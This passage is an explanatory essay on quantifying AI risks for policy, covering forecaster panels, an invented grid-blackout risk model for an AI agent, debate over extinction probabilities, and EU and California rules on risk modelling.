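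Participants in the 2026 workshop disagreed about how much generalists can contribute. Some thought good forecasters could match specialists on certain questions. Others doubted this for highly technical questions, such as how much an AI system's ability helps with one step of a cyberattack, and Jackson and colleagues leave the question open. The doubt is reasonable, but the superforecasters came closer than the virologists to the result of Active Site's trial, which also concerned a technical task. The disagreement matters less for SaferAI's use of superforecasters, because the specialists remain responsible for the estimates. An organiser could test SaferAI's arrangement by adding a superforecaster to half of a set of panels and scoring all the panels on questions with known answers.

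### A grid run by an AI agent

Suppose a government plans to let an AI agent run the national electricity grid and wants to know the chance that the agent will cause a two-week blackout. All the figures in this example are invented.

Grid engineers and machine-learning specialists trace how the agent could cause a long blackout. They estimate a 2% chance each year that the agent starts a serious fault, a 10% chance that the control room does not detect it in time, and a 5% chance that recovery then takes two weeks or more. Multiplying the three gives 0.01% a year, or one such blackout in 10,000 years.

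A judgment analyst asks what the calculation leaves out. The specialists can't name another route, but they agree there is a 5% chance they have missed one with a risk of 1% a year. Accounting for this is another form of the correction for a flawed argument. It adds 5% × 1%, or 0.05% a year, which brings the total to about 0.06%, six times the original figure. Over ten years the risk is about 0.6%.

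The analyst should also ask where the 5% and the 1% came from. A record of how often incidents forced earlier grid studies to add a new route would support the 5%. The specialists can compare the 1% with the history of long blackouts under human operators. If the specialists chose both figures because they were round numbers, the total deserves little trust, though it is still better than one that treats the missing routes as impossible.

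To decide what to investigate first, the team varies one input at a time across the range that its members consider plausible.

| Input | Plausible range | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts a serious fault | 1% to 4% | 0.055% to 0.07% |
| Control room misses it | 5% to 20% | 0.055% to 0.07% |
| Recovery fails | 2% to 20% | 0.054% to 0.09% |
| A missed route exists | 1% to 20% | 0.02% to 0.21% |
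| Annual risk from that route, if it exists | 0.1% to 5% | 0.015% to 0.26% |

The team should look for missed routes first, because a year spent measuring the agent's fault rate more precisely would hardly change the answer. Engineers should do the search, and a good place to start is whatever the safeguards have in common.

Suppose they find that the agent also runs the alarms and plans the restart. They estimate that in a quarter of serious faults, the same software error would silence the alarms and ruin the restart plan. That route alone carries a risk of 2% × 25%, or 0.5% a year, 50 times the specialists' first estimate. The owner can remove most of this risk by installing separate alarms and keeping a restart plan that people can carry out by hand. The team should not cut the 5% allowance for missed routes to zero, because having missed one route is a reason to suspect they missed others.

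The engineers needed extensive knowledge of electricity to answer a question that the analyst could ask without any. Averaging the analyst's guess with the engineers' 0.01% would have changed the estimate but not revealed the fault.

### Decisions the estimate can support

Before the engineers make their discovery, the government's estimate of the risk is 0.06% a year. Suppose a two-week blackout would cost $100 billion, and a permanent team of human operators would halve the risk for $20 million a year. The operators would prevent $30 million of expected damage a year, compared with only $5 million under the original estimate of 0.01%. They are worth hiring only if the risk is above 0.04%, so the decision depends on a number that the specialists at first left out.

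The same estimate can't show that the agent is safe enough to use, because that requires an upper bound. The highest figure in the table, 0.26%, comes from changing only one uncertain input and leaving the others at their central values, so it isn't an upper bound.

A risk limit is usable only if people can check whether it is met, as they can in aviation. Murray and colleagues cite an American rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers can test the parts, and regulators can compare the limit with the record of millions of flights. The first country to let an AI agent run its power grid would have no comparable tests or record, so it could rely only on the risk model.

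In a panel discussion reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said that predictive tools should inform officials up to the moment of decision, but that a person must remain responsible for the decision. On the same panel, Ezra Karger advised researchers to start with the questions policymakers care about rather than with the academic literature. In the grid example, researchers would ask whether the risk exceeds 0.04%, which is easier to answer than how large the risk is.

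### Are extinction probabilities fit for policy?

Estimates of human extinction from AI have few parts that engineers could examine, unlike the grid model, and some critics think governments should ignore them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that such numbers make speculation seem more authoritative than it is. They don't object to the forecasts as research, but they think a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification that reasonable people could accept.

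They consider three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Otherwise, the forecaster has to rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less.

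A good record on other questions does not settle whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their forecasts differ on only one event in 100. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better under a logarithmic score, and about a trillion under a Brier score.

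Those huge numbers depend on the mix of questions. Suppose the two forecast only events that each have a true chance of one in 10,000, and one correctly says 0.01% while the other says 1%. If they forecast 300 independent events, probably none will happen, and that result is about 20 times as likely under the lower figure. Researchers can detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events if they ask about enough of them. They still have to assume that people who are accurate about rare floods or bank failures are also accurate about AI, and the objection to that assumption is strong.

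Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that uncertain forecasters have a reason to choose the higher end of their range, because under the logarithmic score a low forecast does very badly if the event happens. This second argument is weaker. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is about 50 times the lower figure but is also the correct one to use in a decision.

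In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), M. Granger Morgan, who works on engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that experts' probabilities can be a valuable addition to other evidence. He considers verbal descriptions of uncertainty inadequate by themselves, so refusing to use numbers has drawbacks too. But he does not see elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. He would use it only after drawing on the best research available, and only if knowledge will still be insufficient when somebody has to decide.

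Morgan also separates topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which they don't. Applied to AI, this distinction suggests a compromise, since cybersecurity specialists may know enough to estimate how often an attack step succeeds even if nobody knows enough to estimate the probability of extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly accept forecasts of measurable milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects.

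The case for precaution depends on which mistake would be worse. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price thinks the risk of extinction is like the heart attack, so anyone who wants to dismiss it has to meet a much higher standard of proof than someone who wants to investigate it.

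Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who demand restrictions, as in court, because they are asking to limit others' freedom. For the same reason, they set aside arguments that forecasters might be underestimating the risk. The dispute is therefore partly about which mistake is worse, and better forecasts would not resolve it.

The two positions conflict less over modest measures than over costly restrictions on AI development. Price argues for taking the risk seriously, which could mean more research and testing rather than a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They expect costly restrictions to increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy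 should also work if the risk turns out to be high. This is a good objection, because rejecting the probability estimates does not make doing nothing safe.

Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a particular policy would change the risk. Suppose a safety rule would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, the rule would save about 300,000 expected lives out of eight billion. Even if their estimate is 100 times too high, it would save about 3,000, so a cheap rule would be worth adopting either way. But the one hundredth is also a guess, and if the rule instead increased the risk by the same fraction, it would lose as many expected lives as it was meant to save. Evidence about the rule's effect is therefore more valuable than a better estimate of the total risk.

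### What AI companies have agreed to model

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to model such risks, whether or not critics trust the numbers. They can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The "systemic risk modelling" requirement, Measure 3.3, applies to providers of the most advanced models. Murray and colleagues list the kinds of risk that the code treats as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

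The code says providers should use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define them and that researchers have not agreed on any. A company could probably defend anything from a few written scenarios to a full simulation like SaferAI's. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is more specific about the harm, covering risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, but it also leaves the method open.

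Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries and strongly recommend that AI companies use three: lists of risk types, Delphi panels, and matrices that rank risks by likelihood and consequence. They do not think these are enough for catastrophic risks from AI. They also want companies to assess risks both before training a system and before releasing it, and to set up processes that make the results affect decisions. Otherwise, a company can meet a requirement to model risks by producing a document that nobody uses.

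### A checklist for judging an assessment

A reader who has to rely on someone else's estimate can ask:

1. Could people who disagree about the technology still agree on whether the event had happened?
2. Who supplied each important number, and have they had feedback on similar ones?
3. How much of the total allows for routes to disaster that nobody modelled? If the answer is zero, the estimate is probably too low.
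4. Which safeguards could fail from the same cause?
5. Which input changes the result most, and has anyone investigated it?
6. Did someone outside the team try to find mistakes, and would they have caught a planted one?
7. Did the team publish individual estimates and objections along with the combined figure?
8. Would the decision change anywhere within the plausible range, and who decided how much risk is acceptable?
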